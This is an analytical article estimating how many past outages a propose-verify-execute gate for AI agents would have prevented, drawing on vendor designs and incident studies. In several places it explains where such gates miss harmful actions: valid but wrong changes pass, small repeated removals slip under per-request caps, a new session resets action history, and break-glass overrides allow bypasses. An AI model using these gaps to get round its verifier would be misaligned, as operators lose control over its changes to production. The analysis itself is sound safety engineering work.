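# How many real outages would a propose-verify-execute gate for AI agents have prevented?

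## What the gate checks and what counts as preventing an outage

An outage is a period in which an online service stops working, or works badly, for many of its users. An online service depends on servers (computers that answer requests over a network), databases, and configuration, the many settings that control how the servers run. Some outages begin with a broken part or a surge of visitors, while others begin with a deliberate change, such as a new version of a program, an edited setting, or a deletion.

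Software agents built on language models now make some of these changes. An agent here is a model that repeatedly reads the state of a system, picks a tool, uses it and reads the result. Google's site reliability engineers are the staff who keep its services running. According to *AI in SRE*, a white paper on their work by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, an agent called AI Operator is the first responder to alerts from live systems and makes repairs for minor incidents without human approval.

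A language model's output varies from run to run and is sometimes wrong, so an agent with access to a database could delete it by mistake. The propose-verify-execute gate is one safeguard against such errors. The agent may only propose a change. A fixed program, the verifier, accepts or rejects the proposal, and a separate component, the executor, carries out only what the verifier accepted. How many real outages such a gate would have prevented depends heavily on what the verifier checks and what counts as prevention.

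### One change, from proposal to verdict

kanaria007, in *Don’t “Execute” the LLM*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, sets out the pattern in its plainest form, with an example that needs no experience of servers. A company has written a new way of producing invoices. The code already sits on the live system, which engineers call production, but behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on for a chosen share of users. The task is to switch it on for 10% of them.

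An agent with free access might do this by typing a command into a terminal. Behind the gate, it has to submit a typed action, which is an operation with a name ("set the flag's percentage") and declared fields. It also has to submit a change request that lists the service, the environment (production, as opposed to a test copy), the flag, the old and new percentages, a time window, a risk level, the approvals so far, and an identifier for the rollback plan (the instructions for undoing the change). The verifier checks both against its rules.

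| Rule in kanaria007's example | What the request contains | If the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| The service's owner has approved | Yes | Ask for the approval |
| The change falls in a permitted window | 1 to 3 a.m. | Reject |
| The rollout does not jump straight to 100% | Steps of 10, 25, 50 and 100% | Reject |
| The request lists health thresholds | Errors at most 1%; 95% of requests answered within 400 milliseconds | Reject |
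| The request names a rollback plan | Yes | Ask for it |
| The request names a dashboard and an alert policy | Yes | Ask for them |
| High-risk changes have the reliability engineers' approval | Risk is medium, so none needed | Ask for the approval |

If the company permits changes at that hour, every row holds, so the verdict is "accept" and the executor sets the flag to 10%. Without the owner's approval, the verdict would be what kanaria007 calls "degrade", a request for the missing fact, which the agent can collect before proposing again. A rejection includes a reason code so that the agent can propose something else. kanaria007 thinks missing facts are a more common problem than broken rules. Other designs have slightly different outcomes. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* has allow, deny and require approval, while a reference architecture from Oracle has only allow and deny.

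The sample plan mistakenly goes on to 25% after a 15-minute health check, although the request was for 10%. None of the rules in the table compares the plan with the request. kanaria007 does let the verifier adjust a plan before execution, for instance by clipping percentages, but someone has to think of that step and write it.

### Who builds such gates and what they claim for them

By late 2026 several large companies were offering some version of this gate. In March, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, announced a gate that sits outside the agent's code and checks each tool use against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. AWS promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees" in the product's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. In April, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*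 (2026) presented a policy engine that intercepts every action an agent takes and decides in under a tenth of a millisecond 99% of the time. Microsoft adds that no security layer solves every problem.

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool engineers use to describe infrastructure in text files. Terraform first produces a plan listing what would change, then applies it, and HashiCorp puts the policy check between the two steps. In HashiCorp's words, "The agent can propose. It should not decide." An agent without override permission cannot get past a mandatory policy. HashiCorp also offers advisory policies, but these only warn and let the run proceed, so they don't count as a gate here. Oracle, the most cautious of the group, expects the pattern to reduce risk by blocking actions that break specified policies, but says the benefit depends on how much the policies cover and whether the facts supplied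 to the verifier are accurate.

Google's version does more than apply a set of rules. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a control plane called Actus, which turns an agent's request into a concrete plan, confirms that the plan addresses an open incident, checks for other actions in progress, and hands the decision to a human if the risk score is high. They claim that deterministic boundaries under human control will govern what models can do to production, however fast the models develop.

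The most restrictive design comes from a research paper, *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026), which limits repair agents to seven typed actions, including restarting a service, diverting traffic from it, adding capacity and restoring an earlier configuration. A small trusted program checks each proposal and, if it fails, returns the constraint it broke. The agent gets up to three attempts. Deleting a database table is not one of the seven actions, so by default an agent cannot propose it. Bindschaedler reports that agents caused much less harm with this design.

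Microsoft, AWS, HashiCorp and Oracle make their claims without counting the past outages that their gates would have stopped. They mostly claim that a gate enforces its existing rules no matter what the agent says. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many outages involve an action that breaks a rule.

### Checking the proposal and checking its effect

"Verification" has a broad meaning in this field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes mathematical proof, structural analysis of code, and a second language model that criticises a plan. Such a model does not count as the verifier here, because the gate's verifier must return the same verdict whenever it receives the same input.

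The simplest check such a program can run is a type check, which tests that the proposal has the required fields and that each value is of the declared kind and within the declared range. In a percentage field, for example, 10 passes, but 1,000 or a blank fails. A policy check compares the proposal with written rules about who may do what, where and when, such as Oracle's sample rule that nobody deletes production resources without an approved change request.

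An effect check tests what the change does, through either simulation or staged rollout. Google requires every tool that an agent may use to support a dry run, a simulation that predicts the outcome without touching production. A staged rollout applies the change first to a small part of the system, called a canary, and continues only if health measurements stay normal.

Some descriptions of the gate include staged rollout. kanaria007's includes it in two of the seven rules above and requires the executor to check the error rate between steps. The counts of prevented outages credit staged rollout separately because it checks the results of a change rather than the proposal. It is also older than AI agents and works just as well on changes that no verifier examined. If the counts credited the gate with every fault that staged rollout caught, the total would mostly measure the effect of staged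 rollout.

Suppose the new invoice code adds sales tax twice. The request has all its fields and breaks no policy, so it passes the type and policy checks. Staged rollout limits the damage to a tenth of the customers, but the damage stops there only if somebody measures something the bug affects. The two measurements in kanaria007's example are errors and response time, and the extra tax may not affect either.

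### Why a gate passes errors that its rules do not express

The reason is almost a matter of definition, and *ActGov* (2026) has the notation to make it exact. Before each action the system boils down the proposed call and the relevant history into a record *r*. A function *V* takes this record and the set of policies *P* and returns one of two values:

*V*(*r*, *P*) = allow or deny

The tool runs if and only if the verdict is "allow". Two proposals with the same record always get the same verdict. Correct invoice code and code that doubles the tax give identical records, since no field describes the code's arithmetic, so the gate must accept both or reject both. Fixing this requires another field or another rule rather than more careful engineering of the verifier.

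Afoud and Wu (2026) write in *VReAct* that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness", and their pilot experiment includes an example. An agent had to answer a question about explorers by splitting it into four steps. The second step returned the wrong navigator, but every check passed because the answer was not empty, had the right type, and appeared in a text the agent had retrieved. The third step then used the wrong answer. A rule comparing what step two produced (a person) with what step three needed (a region) would have caught the mistake, but Afoud and Wu identified that rule after seeing the failure.

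How much a verifier can catch also depends on the design of the form. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) separates clean failures, in which the system refuses an action and the agent can try again, from silent ones, in which the action takes effect in the wrong place and raises no error. For example, if an agent edits a file by line number and the file has shifted by one line since the agent read it, "replace lines 40 to 52" overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the agent also has to quote the text it means to replace, the quotation won't match the text at the wrong place, and a strict program will refuse the edit. Requiring more information in the form therefore turns some silent failures into clean ones. Althoubi states that the method cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect.

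A well-formed but wrong change passes the type checks and the standing rules but still causes harm. How useful the gate is depends largely on the share of outages that began with such a change.

### Gates A, B and C

Since "the gate" can mean anything from a check for blank fields to a thick book of policies, the counts use three strengths of it. Gate A has type checks only. Gate B adds five standing rules, that is, general policies written before the outage and without knowledge of it:

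1. A deletion in production needs a second person's approval.
2. No change may remove more than a set share of servers, routes (the entries that direct network traffic) or records at once.
3. The environment named in the proposal must match the credentials in use.
4. The proposal must name a rollback plan.
5. The change must fall within a permitted time window.

The rules on the list are all ordinary. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) mentions two-person approval and a ban on global restarts at peak traffic as sample policies. HashiCorp recommends credentials that reach only one project, and kanaria007 requires the rollback plan and the window. This makes the test fairer, because a careful company could plausibly have had these rules in force before its outage.

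The second rule is hard to enforce because the verifier needs live data about the system. Removing 50 servers is trivial for a company with 10,000 but disastrous for one with 60, and the proposal doesn't include the total. Google's control plane checks spare capacity before it drains a group of servers, an action that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk during a regional peak. Counting servers may not be enough. In records of live traffic from the Chinese company Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service affected 8 services in the median case and 177 in the worst. This set of affected services, called the restart's blast radius, changes as the system runs. Bindschaedler's gate relies on an automatically generated map of these dependencies and cannot compensate for errors in it.

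A cap must also count an agent's earlier actions. An agent that removes 4% of the original servers five times in ten minutes has removed a fifth of them, yet each request passes a 5% limit. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so AWS released a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier actions. These rules can still miss a breach of the cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of a rule that caps total transfers at $5,000 when three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. The two versions differ by one word. According to AWS's documentation, *Temporal policies*, the history also covers only a single session, whose identifier the caller supplies, so a new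 session resets the count to zero.

The fourth rule has a different weakness, because confirming that a rollback plan has an identifier, as the verifier can, doesn't show that the plan works. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far their effects can be restored or compensated, and by default its gate asks for confirmation for the upper three. But whoever runs the system has to supply the backups and recovery commands. Bindschaedler points out that even an action with a perfect inverse can do harm before anyone reverses it.

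Gate C adds hindsight rules, policies that someone would write only after seeing the outage they are meant to prevent. For example, Afoud and Wu's agent once submitted a literal placeholder instead of an answer, and it passed all seven checks on answers. The rule added afterwards to block it took three lines of code. Many outages look this easy to prevent in hindsight, so Gate C serves as an upper limit rather than a forecast. Even that limit is probably too high, because a new rule can also block good changes. Althoubi remarks that a verifier that refuses everything is safe and useless. Accounts of outages describe only changes that went wrong, so they can't show how many good changes a new rule would have blocked.

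### Verdicts and the formula

A count relies on postmortems. A postmortem is a written account of an outage, its causes and the planned repairs, usually by the organisation that had the outage. The first step is to identify the trigger, the event that started the outage, as distinct from the older weaknesses that let it spread. The next is to work out what each gate would have done if the trigger had been submitted as a proposal. It does not matter whether a person, a script or an agent actually made the change. Each outage gets one of six verdicts, and if several gates would have stopped the change, the weakest of them is credited. The examples in the table are invented.

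| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed change | The trigger was not a change that a gate could have examined | A data centre loses power |
| Stopped by A | The change breaks a type | A percentage field contains 1,000 |
| Stopped by B | The types hold, but the change breaks a standing rule | One command removes 40% of the servers |
| Stopped only by C | A rule written afterwards would catch it without blocking ordinary work | Two regions receive the same network address |
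| Accepted | No reasonable rule about the proposal would catch it | The invoice code adds tax twice |
| Cannot tell | The postmortem omits the detail that would decide | "A configuration change caused the disruption" |

Approvals need a convention. If the postmortem shows that a second person had already approved a deletion, the first standing rule holds and cannot count as having stopped anything. If nobody had, the verdict is "stopped by B", although a second person might well have waved the deletion through. That possibility goes into the last term of the formula:

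prevented share = (share of outages that began with a proposed change) × (share of those changes that break a type or rule) × (chance that the verifier works and nobody bypasses it)

The last term also covers bugs in the verifier, stale data about the system, and engineers who bypass the gate in an emergency. Bindschaedler's design permits such bypasses for irreversible actions through a "break-glass" override.

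Here is the formula with invented numbers. Out of 100 outages, 40 involve no proposed change. Of the other 60, Gate A stops 3, Gate B stops a further 12, only Gate C would stop another 10, the gate accepts 30, and 5 are unclear. The verifier works, and nobody bypasses it, nine times out of ten. For Gate B the first term is 60/100, the second is 15/60 and the third is 0.9:

0.60 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.135

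Gate B would have prevented 13.5% of the outages, compared with 2.7% for Gate A and 22.5% for Gate C. If all five unclear cases turned out to break a standing rule, Gate B's share would rise to 18%. If instead the verifier never failed and nobody bypassed it, Gate B's share would rise from 13.5% to only 15%, because the 30 accepted changes would also pass a perfect verifier.

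## What incident statistics say about changes and valid mistakes

A gate can only prevent outages that begin with a proposed change. The share of outages that begin this way is the first term of the formula, and several companies and research groups have published relevant figures. Figures for the second term, the share of those changes that break a type or a rule, are harder to find. The closest evidence comes from studies of wrong settings. Some of these studies separate values the software forbids from values it permits.

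### How often a change is the trigger

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* is the largest published tally. It gives percentages for a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, which engineers wrote on a standard template that records the trigger separately from the root cause. Most of the outages followed a "push", a deliberate release to the live system. A binary push installs a new version of a program, and a configuration push changes settings.

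| Trigger | Share of outages | Did a proposed change start it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary push | 37% | Yes, a code release |
| Configuration push | 31% | Yes |
| User behaviour change | 9% | No |
| Processing pipeline | 6% | Unclear |
| Service provider change | 5% | Yes, but another company's |
| Performance decay | 5% | No |
| Capacity management | 5% | Unclear |
| Hardware | 2% | No |

Google doesn't define the categories, so the last column is a judgement based on their names. The two kinds of push add up to 68%. If every pipeline and capacity outage also started with something an operator did, the total would be 79%. These figures could be slightly too high. Google calls these the "top eight" triggers, yet they sum to exactly 100%, so the percentages may leave out outages with rarer triggers.

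Configuration pushes triggered almost a third of the outages, but configuration isn't among the top five root causes in Google's table. The top five are software (41.35%), development process failures (20.23%), complex system behaviours (16.90%), deployment planning (6.74%) and network failure (2.75%).

The tables differ because one lists triggers and the other lists root causes. Suppose an engineer doubles the amount of memory a program may use. The new value is valid, but a years-old bug makes the program crash when it uses more than the old limit. The trigger is a configuration push, and the root cause is software. Software was the root cause of 41% of outages, but binary pushes, which release new software, triggered only 37%. If both tables cover the same outages, some software faults must have caused outages without a new release.

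A gate examines the event that triggers an outage, so the triggers set the upper limit on how many outages it could have prevented. The root causes suggest that a real gate would have prevented far fewer, because a request to change a setting wouldn't show an old bug in the program. Deployment planning, the root cause that sounds most like what the standing rules on rollback plans, time windows and size cover, accounts for less than 7% of root causes.

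### Why code releases are a special case

A gate on operational actions would receive a binary push as a single typed action, such as "install version 5.2 of the payment service on 10% of its servers". It could check that action against the standing rules, but it would not check the code in version 5.2. Code review and automated tests do, but companies had both long before they had agents, and neither is part of the gate. So the ceiling is 68% for a gate that handles every push, and 31% for one that can only catch a fault written into the proposal.

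Whether an outage counts as a binary push or a configuration push also depends on how a company releases features. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) explains that Facebook's engineers commonly put unfinished code on the live system behind feature flags, then use a tool called Gatekeeper to switch it on in stages, first for the engineers developing it, then for other employees, and eventually for everybody. If the new feature crashes at the last stage, the trigger is a configuration change, though the fault arrived earlier in a code release. Another company might activate the same feature as soon as it installs the new version, and would record the crash as a binary push. Google's split of 37% and 31% would not apply to either company, but the total of 68% might.

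### Fewer changes, fewer incidents

The timing of Facebook's incidents also supports the idea that changes cause most of the trouble. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) examined when the company missed its internal reliability targets. These incidents were much rarer on weekends, although people used the site about as heavily as on other days. The only two weeks without an incident in one six-month period were Christmas week and the week in which employees write reviews of their colleagues.

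A week of writing reviews should not have reduced incidents if failing machines or surges of visitors caused most of them. Maurer concludes that the infrastructure mostly recovers on its own when a machine breaks, and explicitly doesn't blame carelessness. Facebook also made changes at weekends. *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, Continuous Delivery 2.0's summary of Tang and colleagues' paper, reports that the configuration system still handled about a third of its busiest weekday volume at weekends, and that automated tools made 39% of all submissions.

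But Maurer gives no percentage to use in the formula. Facebook's targets were strict, so most of these incidents were too minor for users to notice. Larger incidents may have different causes.

In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) found the same weekly pattern beyond Facebook. They collected failure reports from operators and users of cloud services, websites and online games over 17 years, with gaps. Recent web and cloud services failed more on weekdays, often with a peak from Tuesday to Thursday, whereas failures in an older archive were spread evenly over the week. The researchers conjecture that new versions cause this pattern, since neither hardware nor users change much within a week.

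That last assumption is doubtful for services that people use at work. Talluri and colleagues found that outages from overload tended to begin between midday on Wednesday and Thursday evening, and that two of the game services failed more at the end of the week, when people play. Heavy use on certain days can therefore produce a weekly pattern of outages that engineers did not cause. Facebook's steady traffic rules out this explanation, so Maurer's evidence is stronger, even though it comes from one company.

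### What public reports add

Most companies keep their postmortems private, so outsiders can study only the published ones. Dan Luu, in *Reading postmortems*, searched for "global outage postmortem" and found that configuration changes had caused about half of the outages in the results. Luu, who had also read internal postmortems at Google and Microsoft, calls configuration bugs the most common cause of really bad outages. He also cites the computer scientist Jim Gray, who in 1985 attributed 42% of failures to operator actions, system configuration and maintenance.

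Luu's half is higher than Google's 31%, but it covers only global outages, which are the worst cases. Luu points out that companies almost never send risky code to all their machines at once, while many of them did so with settings. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast episode with two of the company's engineers, Joe Romano says that a new setting regularly reaches every server in five seconds or less. A mistake that spreads so quickly is more likely to become a global outage than the same mistake in a slow code release.

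*Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, suggests that people may remember the postmortems that mention configuration and forget the rest, which would weaken Luu's estimate of half. It also suggests a base rate illusion, in which configuration changes turn up in more incidents simply because there are more of them. A high base rate would not lower the gate's ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the share of outages that involve configuration changes, not on how dangerous each change is.

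The base rate does affect how much a gate would disrupt normal work. Romano says people and automated tools together make thousands or tens of thousands of configuration changes an hour at Meta. At 10,000 an hour, a gate that wrongly refused one good change in a thousand would refuse ten every hour.

Luu admits that public postmortems are not a representative sample. He says human error appears less often in them than in the internal postmortems at Google and Microsoft, even though those two companies automate more than most. He guesses that companies are reluctant to publish when the cause was a risky manual procedure. If he is right, public records contain too few mistyped commands and accidental deletions, which are the outages that standing rules should be best at preventing. But Luu also often saw postmortems in which a second person had watched or confirmed the risky step and the outage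 happened anyway, which is a reason not to expect too much of the rule on approving deletions.

Newer datasets are larger but give few usable percentages. Talluri and colleagues read the 2020 failure reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud by hand and sorted the causes into seven classes. Configuration errors were the most common cause, followed by overload and network problems, and their lead was widest in outages that hit several regions. But the reports gave no cause for 122 events, or 45.69%, which implies about 267 events in total. A few more lacked other details, leaving roughly 136 to classify. They write that configuration errors caused "the majority". If that means more than half of the 136, configuration errors caused at least a quarter of all 267 events, and the true share could be far higher. The study left out Amazon's cloud because Amazon had given a cause for only 2.1%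 of its events.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 incident reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace, of which 911 include a root cause. Its purpose is to test whether language models can diagnose incidents. It lists configuration errors, software bugs and dependencies between services among the causes, but doesn't count how many incidents each one caused. Even a full count would be skewed towards Atlassian, which wrote 429 of the reports.

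Two of their examples show how vague a published cause can be. On 27 April 2022 Gmail delivered messages late or not at all for about an hour. According to the report, Google's engineers often change settings to improve performance, and one such change "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". In July 2022 customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours because of a configuration change in the system that spreads traffic over servers. Neither description includes the setting, its old value or its new one. Both outages count towards the ceiling, but the verdict for all three gates is "cannot tell". Google did promise to roll out future Gmail changes of this kind in stages instead of globally, so its engineers evidently thought an effect check was the remedy.

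### How many wrong settings have valid values

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) directly examined whether wrong settings were valid. The study used a random sample of 546 resolved configuration errors that users had reported. Of these, 309 came from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers, and the other 237 came from four free programs: the operating system CentOS, the database MySQL, the web server Apache, and OpenLDAP, which stores directories such as lists of user accounts.

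Most of the configuration errors that Yin and colleagues studied were parameter mistakes, in which someone gave a setting the wrong value. The rest involved incompatible software or badly arranged components. They divided the parameter mistakes into illegal values, which break a format or another rule of the software, and legal values, which break no rule but still cause trouble.

| System | Errors in the sample | Share that were parameter mistakes | Share of parameter mistakes with a legal value |
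|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 309 | 79.6% | 46.3% |
| CentOS | 60 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| MySQL | 55 | 85.5% | 51.1% |
| Apache | 60 | 83.4% | 54.0% |
| OpenLDAP | 62 | 79.0% | 46.9% |

Multiplying out the percentages gives about 434 parameter mistakes, 214 of them with legal values. That is 49%, or almost exactly half.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two settings. The storage system's name field accepts only lower-case letters, so "iqn_DEV_domain" is illegal. In MySQL, setting AutoCommit to "True" is legal but can slow the database down. Hu, Huang and Huang (2020), in *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration*, call the second kind a specious configuration, one that is valid but performs unexpectedly badly in production. They note that even careful administrators may fail to foresee this.

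Many illegal values pass a type check, so Gate A would not stop them. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a website's code could keep up to 400 connections to its database open, while the database accepted only 300. Both values are whole numbers in a sensible range, so only comparing them reveals the mistake. Such inconsistencies made up between 12.2% and 29.7% of parameter mistakes, depending on the system. None of Gate B's five rules compares two settings, so this mistake counts as "stopped only by C". A careful company could have written a rule against this conflict in advance, because the conflict is easy to understand once one knows about both settings.

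Between 21.7% and 57.3% of all the errors involved configuration outside the system under study, sometimes on a different machine. A verifier that checks only the proposed file couldn't compare it with that outside configuration.

Gate A is best suited to catching mistakes that are purely of format. These accounted for 69% of the illegal values in OpenLDAP but 26% or less in each of the other four systems. Some of them would still pass a simple type check. Apache, for instance, needs one extension listed before another, and each line looks valid on its own.

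Most legal values belong under "accepted". The exceptions are legal values that break a standing rule, such as a setting that takes half the servers out of use. Yin and colleagues had no reason to count these exceptions separately.

Their sample differs from Google's outages in important ways. It includes only errors that customers and users reported, so it omits mistakes that people fixed on their own. In each of the five systems, more than half of the errors arose when somebody used a system or feature for the first time, whereas an on-call agent mostly changes things that already work. Only between 9.7% and 27.3% of the errors made a system completely unavailable, and most of the others disabled part of it.

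### Facebook's three classes of configuration error

Tang and colleagues studied errors much closer to the outages in question, because engineers made them while changing a large live service. They reviewed three months of high-impact incidents at Facebook. According to Continuous Delivery 2.0, 16% of these incidents involved configuration management, and the errors fell into three classes.

| Class | What it means | Verdict |
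|---|---|---|
| Obvious error | A mistake that is easy to detect, such as a typo | Stopped by A if the typo breaks a type |
| Subtle error | A setting that causes a problem with load which is hard to predict | Accepted, unless it exceeds B's cap on removals |
| Valid change that exposes a bug | The fault is in the code, and the new setting brings it out | Accepted |

The condition in the first row matters because a type check catches only some simple errors. It catches Maurer's examples, which are a misspelt field name and text where the program expects a whole number. Typing 10 instead of 100 is just as simple a mistake, but it passes the check because 10 is a valid number. Only a narrower range, or a rule about how far a value may move at once, would catch it.

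Gate A would have prevented at most 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents by checking configuration, and only if every configuration incident had come from a typo that broke a type. The real figure must be lower, because two of the three classes contain no obvious mistake. Tang and colleagues list four safeguards that Facebook already had between an engineer and production: automatic validators that test the values, review by a colleague, trial runs in a sandbox for settings that affect the website and apps, and a staged rollout. The incidents counted had got past these safeguards or around them.

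Facebook's cases varied widely, as three of them show. In the first, the program that reads a setting and the agreed structure of that setting went live out of sync. A verifier could compare the two versions, but only if the proposal included both. In the second, the staged rollout stopped a change because it was filling the logs. This check of the change's effects caught a problem that probably no rule about the proposal would have predicted. In the third, the staged rollout was the only check that detected a problem. It rejected the change but could not block it, and the engineer went ahead anyway. The change was well formed, but servers crashed because of a race condition in the code, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

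The third class of error still occurs. *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an @Scale talk by Meta engineers, warns that a settings change can expose a bug within seconds, as quickly as it can switch on a feature. In the 2026 podcast, Romano describes a setting that crashed everything it reached. The person who proposed it saw health checks fail during a small trial, assumed the checks were unreliable, and tried again. Meta's software for comparing repeated trials detected the pattern and told the person to stop, which Romano believes prevented a major site outage.

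Facebook's 16% doesn't necessarily contradict Google's 31%, because Google counted triggers in thousands of postmortems over seven years, while Facebook counted high-impact incidents over three months. Facebook had also put more protection around its settings than most companies did at the time. But if 16% is closer to the truth for a well-run company, estimates based on Google's 31% are about twice as high as they should be.

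### The two answers combined

Google's share of outages that began with a configuration push can be multiplied by Yin and colleagues' share of configuration errors with illegal values. About 434 of the 546 errors were parameter mistakes (79.5%), and about 220 of those had illegal values (50.7%):

0.31 × 0.795 × 0.507 ≈ 0.125

By these figures, 12.5% of outages began with a setting that broke one of the software's rules. Gate A would have caught the settings behind 5% to 9% of outages, assuming a type check catches every invalid setting except values that were only inconsistent with one another. The other outages can be divided up the same way.

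| How the outage began | Share of all outages | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Setting with an illegal value, visible on its own | 5 to 9% | Stopped by A |
| Settings that contradict each other | 3 to 7% | Stopped only by C |
| Setting with a legal value | 12% | Accepted |
| Incompatible or badly arranged components | 6% | Accepted or cannot tell |
| Code release | 37% | Accepted, unless it breaks a standing rule |
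| Anything else | 32% | Mostly no proposed change |

Well-formed but wrong settings are about as common as illegal ones. When code releases are included, most of the faulty changes are well-formed, because a buggy release normally has a valid version number and list of servers.

Gate A's 5 to 9% is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that Google's engineers made the same mix of mistakes as a storage company's customers, which is almost certainly false. Large companies test settings automatically before using them, so illegal values should be rarer in their outages than in support requests from people setting up a database for the first time. Adjusting for Facebook's lower share of configuration incidents would reduce the estimate to between 2.5% and 5%.

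The data also predate any company letting language models make changes in production. Yin and colleagues published in 2011, and Google's sample ends in 2017. We can't tell from these numbers whether agents make more or fewer errors of form than engineers do, and either may be true.

The largest gap in these statistics concerns Gate B, because they don't record the facts that the five standing rules test. Google, Facebook, and Yin and colleagues sorted failures to improve their own systems and tools, so they had no reason to record those facts. For example, a code release that went to every server at once and one that went to 1% of them both count as a "binary push". Finding out what the rules would have stopped requires reading the postmortems individually.

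## Tests of checking tools against past failures

Researchers have used failure reports to study questions like this since at least 2003. The studies below tested checks that a propose-verify-execute gate could contain, from simple type checks to trial runs on real traffic, but none tested such a gate itself. Most of their samples consist of failures that began with a wrong setting or an operator's mistake, so the results are evidence about the second term of the formula, not the first.

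### Forty failures at an Internet portal

For *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) obtained confidential problem records from three large services. They examined 40 failures at one of them, a portal with e-mail and newsgroups, and judged which techniques would have prevented each failure, made it milder or shortened it. The portal's staff had often filled in the database forms wrongly, so the researchers relied on the operators' written accounts instead.

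Online testing, or testing the live system to find faults before users do, would have helped in 26 of the 40 cases (65%). Better monitoring would have helped in more than ten and extra redundancy in nine. Automatically checking configuration files against known constraints, the technique closest to a gate, also looked useful but ranked below online testing and monitoring. These numbers include failures that a technique would only have made less severe, not prevented. However, the portal already did some testing and monitoring, so the 40 failures had got past those measures.

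The online tests that would have helped were fairly elaborate, such as posting a news article and checking that it appeared. In one failure, an operator set up a mail server without a program that looks up user names, not realising that the server needed it. The server then silently discarded users' newsgroup posts. The setting broke no configuration rules, so all three gates would probably have accepted it, but a test post would have exposed the problem. Oppenheimer and colleagues warn that such tests are hard to write and must be updated whenever the service changes.

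Standing rules would have done better in another case. An operator accidentally shut down three of the six servers for one group of users, using a separate command for each. Some services ran at half their normal performance for 37 minutes because somebody had to travel to the building to restart the machines. The researchers concluded that only redundancy, a second way to control the servers remotely, could have helped. But a rule against removing more than a third of the servers would have blocked the third command, provided it counted the two servers already shut down.

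In a third case, an operator wiped a machine that held the last copy of a service's problem-tracking database. The disk with the main copy had failed earlier that day, and the tape backup had not run for a year and a half. Gate B gets credit here because it would have required a second person to approve the deletion. But that person probably would not have objected, because nobody had yet noticed that the main copy was gone.

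### Mistakes by volunteers on a test service

Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, tested a check by experiment instead of judging it from reports. They built an auction site modelled on eBay, with two web servers, five application servers (which run the site's own program) and one database. They recorded every command as 21 volunteers, from graduate students to professional system administrators, maintained and repaired the site. The volunteers made 42 mistakes in 43 sessions, including 24 wrong settings and 14 incorrect restarts.

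The researchers' remedy was a validation step. An operator works on a server cut off from the public. The system then sends this server copies of real requests and compares its answers with those of a server known to work. The server goes back into service only if it passes.

Nagaraja and colleagues replayed 40 of the 42 mistakes from scripts, and validation caught 26. They could not reproduce the other two but assumed validation would have caught them, which gives 28 of 42, or two thirds. They estimated that ordinary testing in a separate copy of the site would have caught only 17. An operator who tests in a separate copy still has to change settings when moving the work to the live site, and can make a new mistake there.

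Validation was much worse at catching latent errors, which do no harm until something else happens. It caught 22 of the 29 replayed errors that had an immediate effect but only 4 of the 11 latent ones.

The experiment also included a small test of a checker that only reads the configuration. When volunteers upgraded the web server Apache, Apache's built-in syntax checker caught three settings that the new version no longer allowed. It missed two faulty but well-formed configurations, one that never told Apache which requests to forward to the application servers and one with the wrong path to a helper program.

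The 14 mistakes that validation missed include unnecessary restarts and hardware replacements. Validation can show that a restarted server works, but not that it needed restarting. A standing rule has an advantage here. While adding an application server, five volunteers each shut down both web servers at once and took the whole site offline, which Gate B's cap on removals would have prevented. If each of these shutdowns is one of the 42 mistakes, the cap alone would have prevented 12% of them. The cap would also have interfered with another task, moving the database to a faster machine, which required volunteers to take the whole site down.

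### Running the code that uses a setting

*Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage*, by Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), presented PCheck, a tool that targets latent errors. One example in the paper is a setting that holds the location of a program for phoning technical support after a crash. If the location is wrong, nobody finds out until the system crashes and the call fails.

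PCheck finds the code that will later use a setting, copies it, and runs the copy when the software starts. Before running the copy, it works out any other values the code needs and replaces dangerous operations with harmless ones. In the example, it checks that the phoning program exists and can run, but doesn't place a call.

The researchers tried PCheck on 58 latent errors. It caught 15 of 21 historical errors that had caused real failures (71.4%) and 29 of 37 new ones that the researchers had found in current software (78.4%). With samples this small, the gap between the two rates amounts to one or two errors. PCheck caught all 20 errors of type, format or permitted option, 14 of 19 wrong file locations, and 10 of the remaining 19 errors. An existing tool that infers each setting's type and checks the value against it caught 26 of the 58 errors (45%), with 7 fewer historical errors and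 11 fewer new ones than PCheck.

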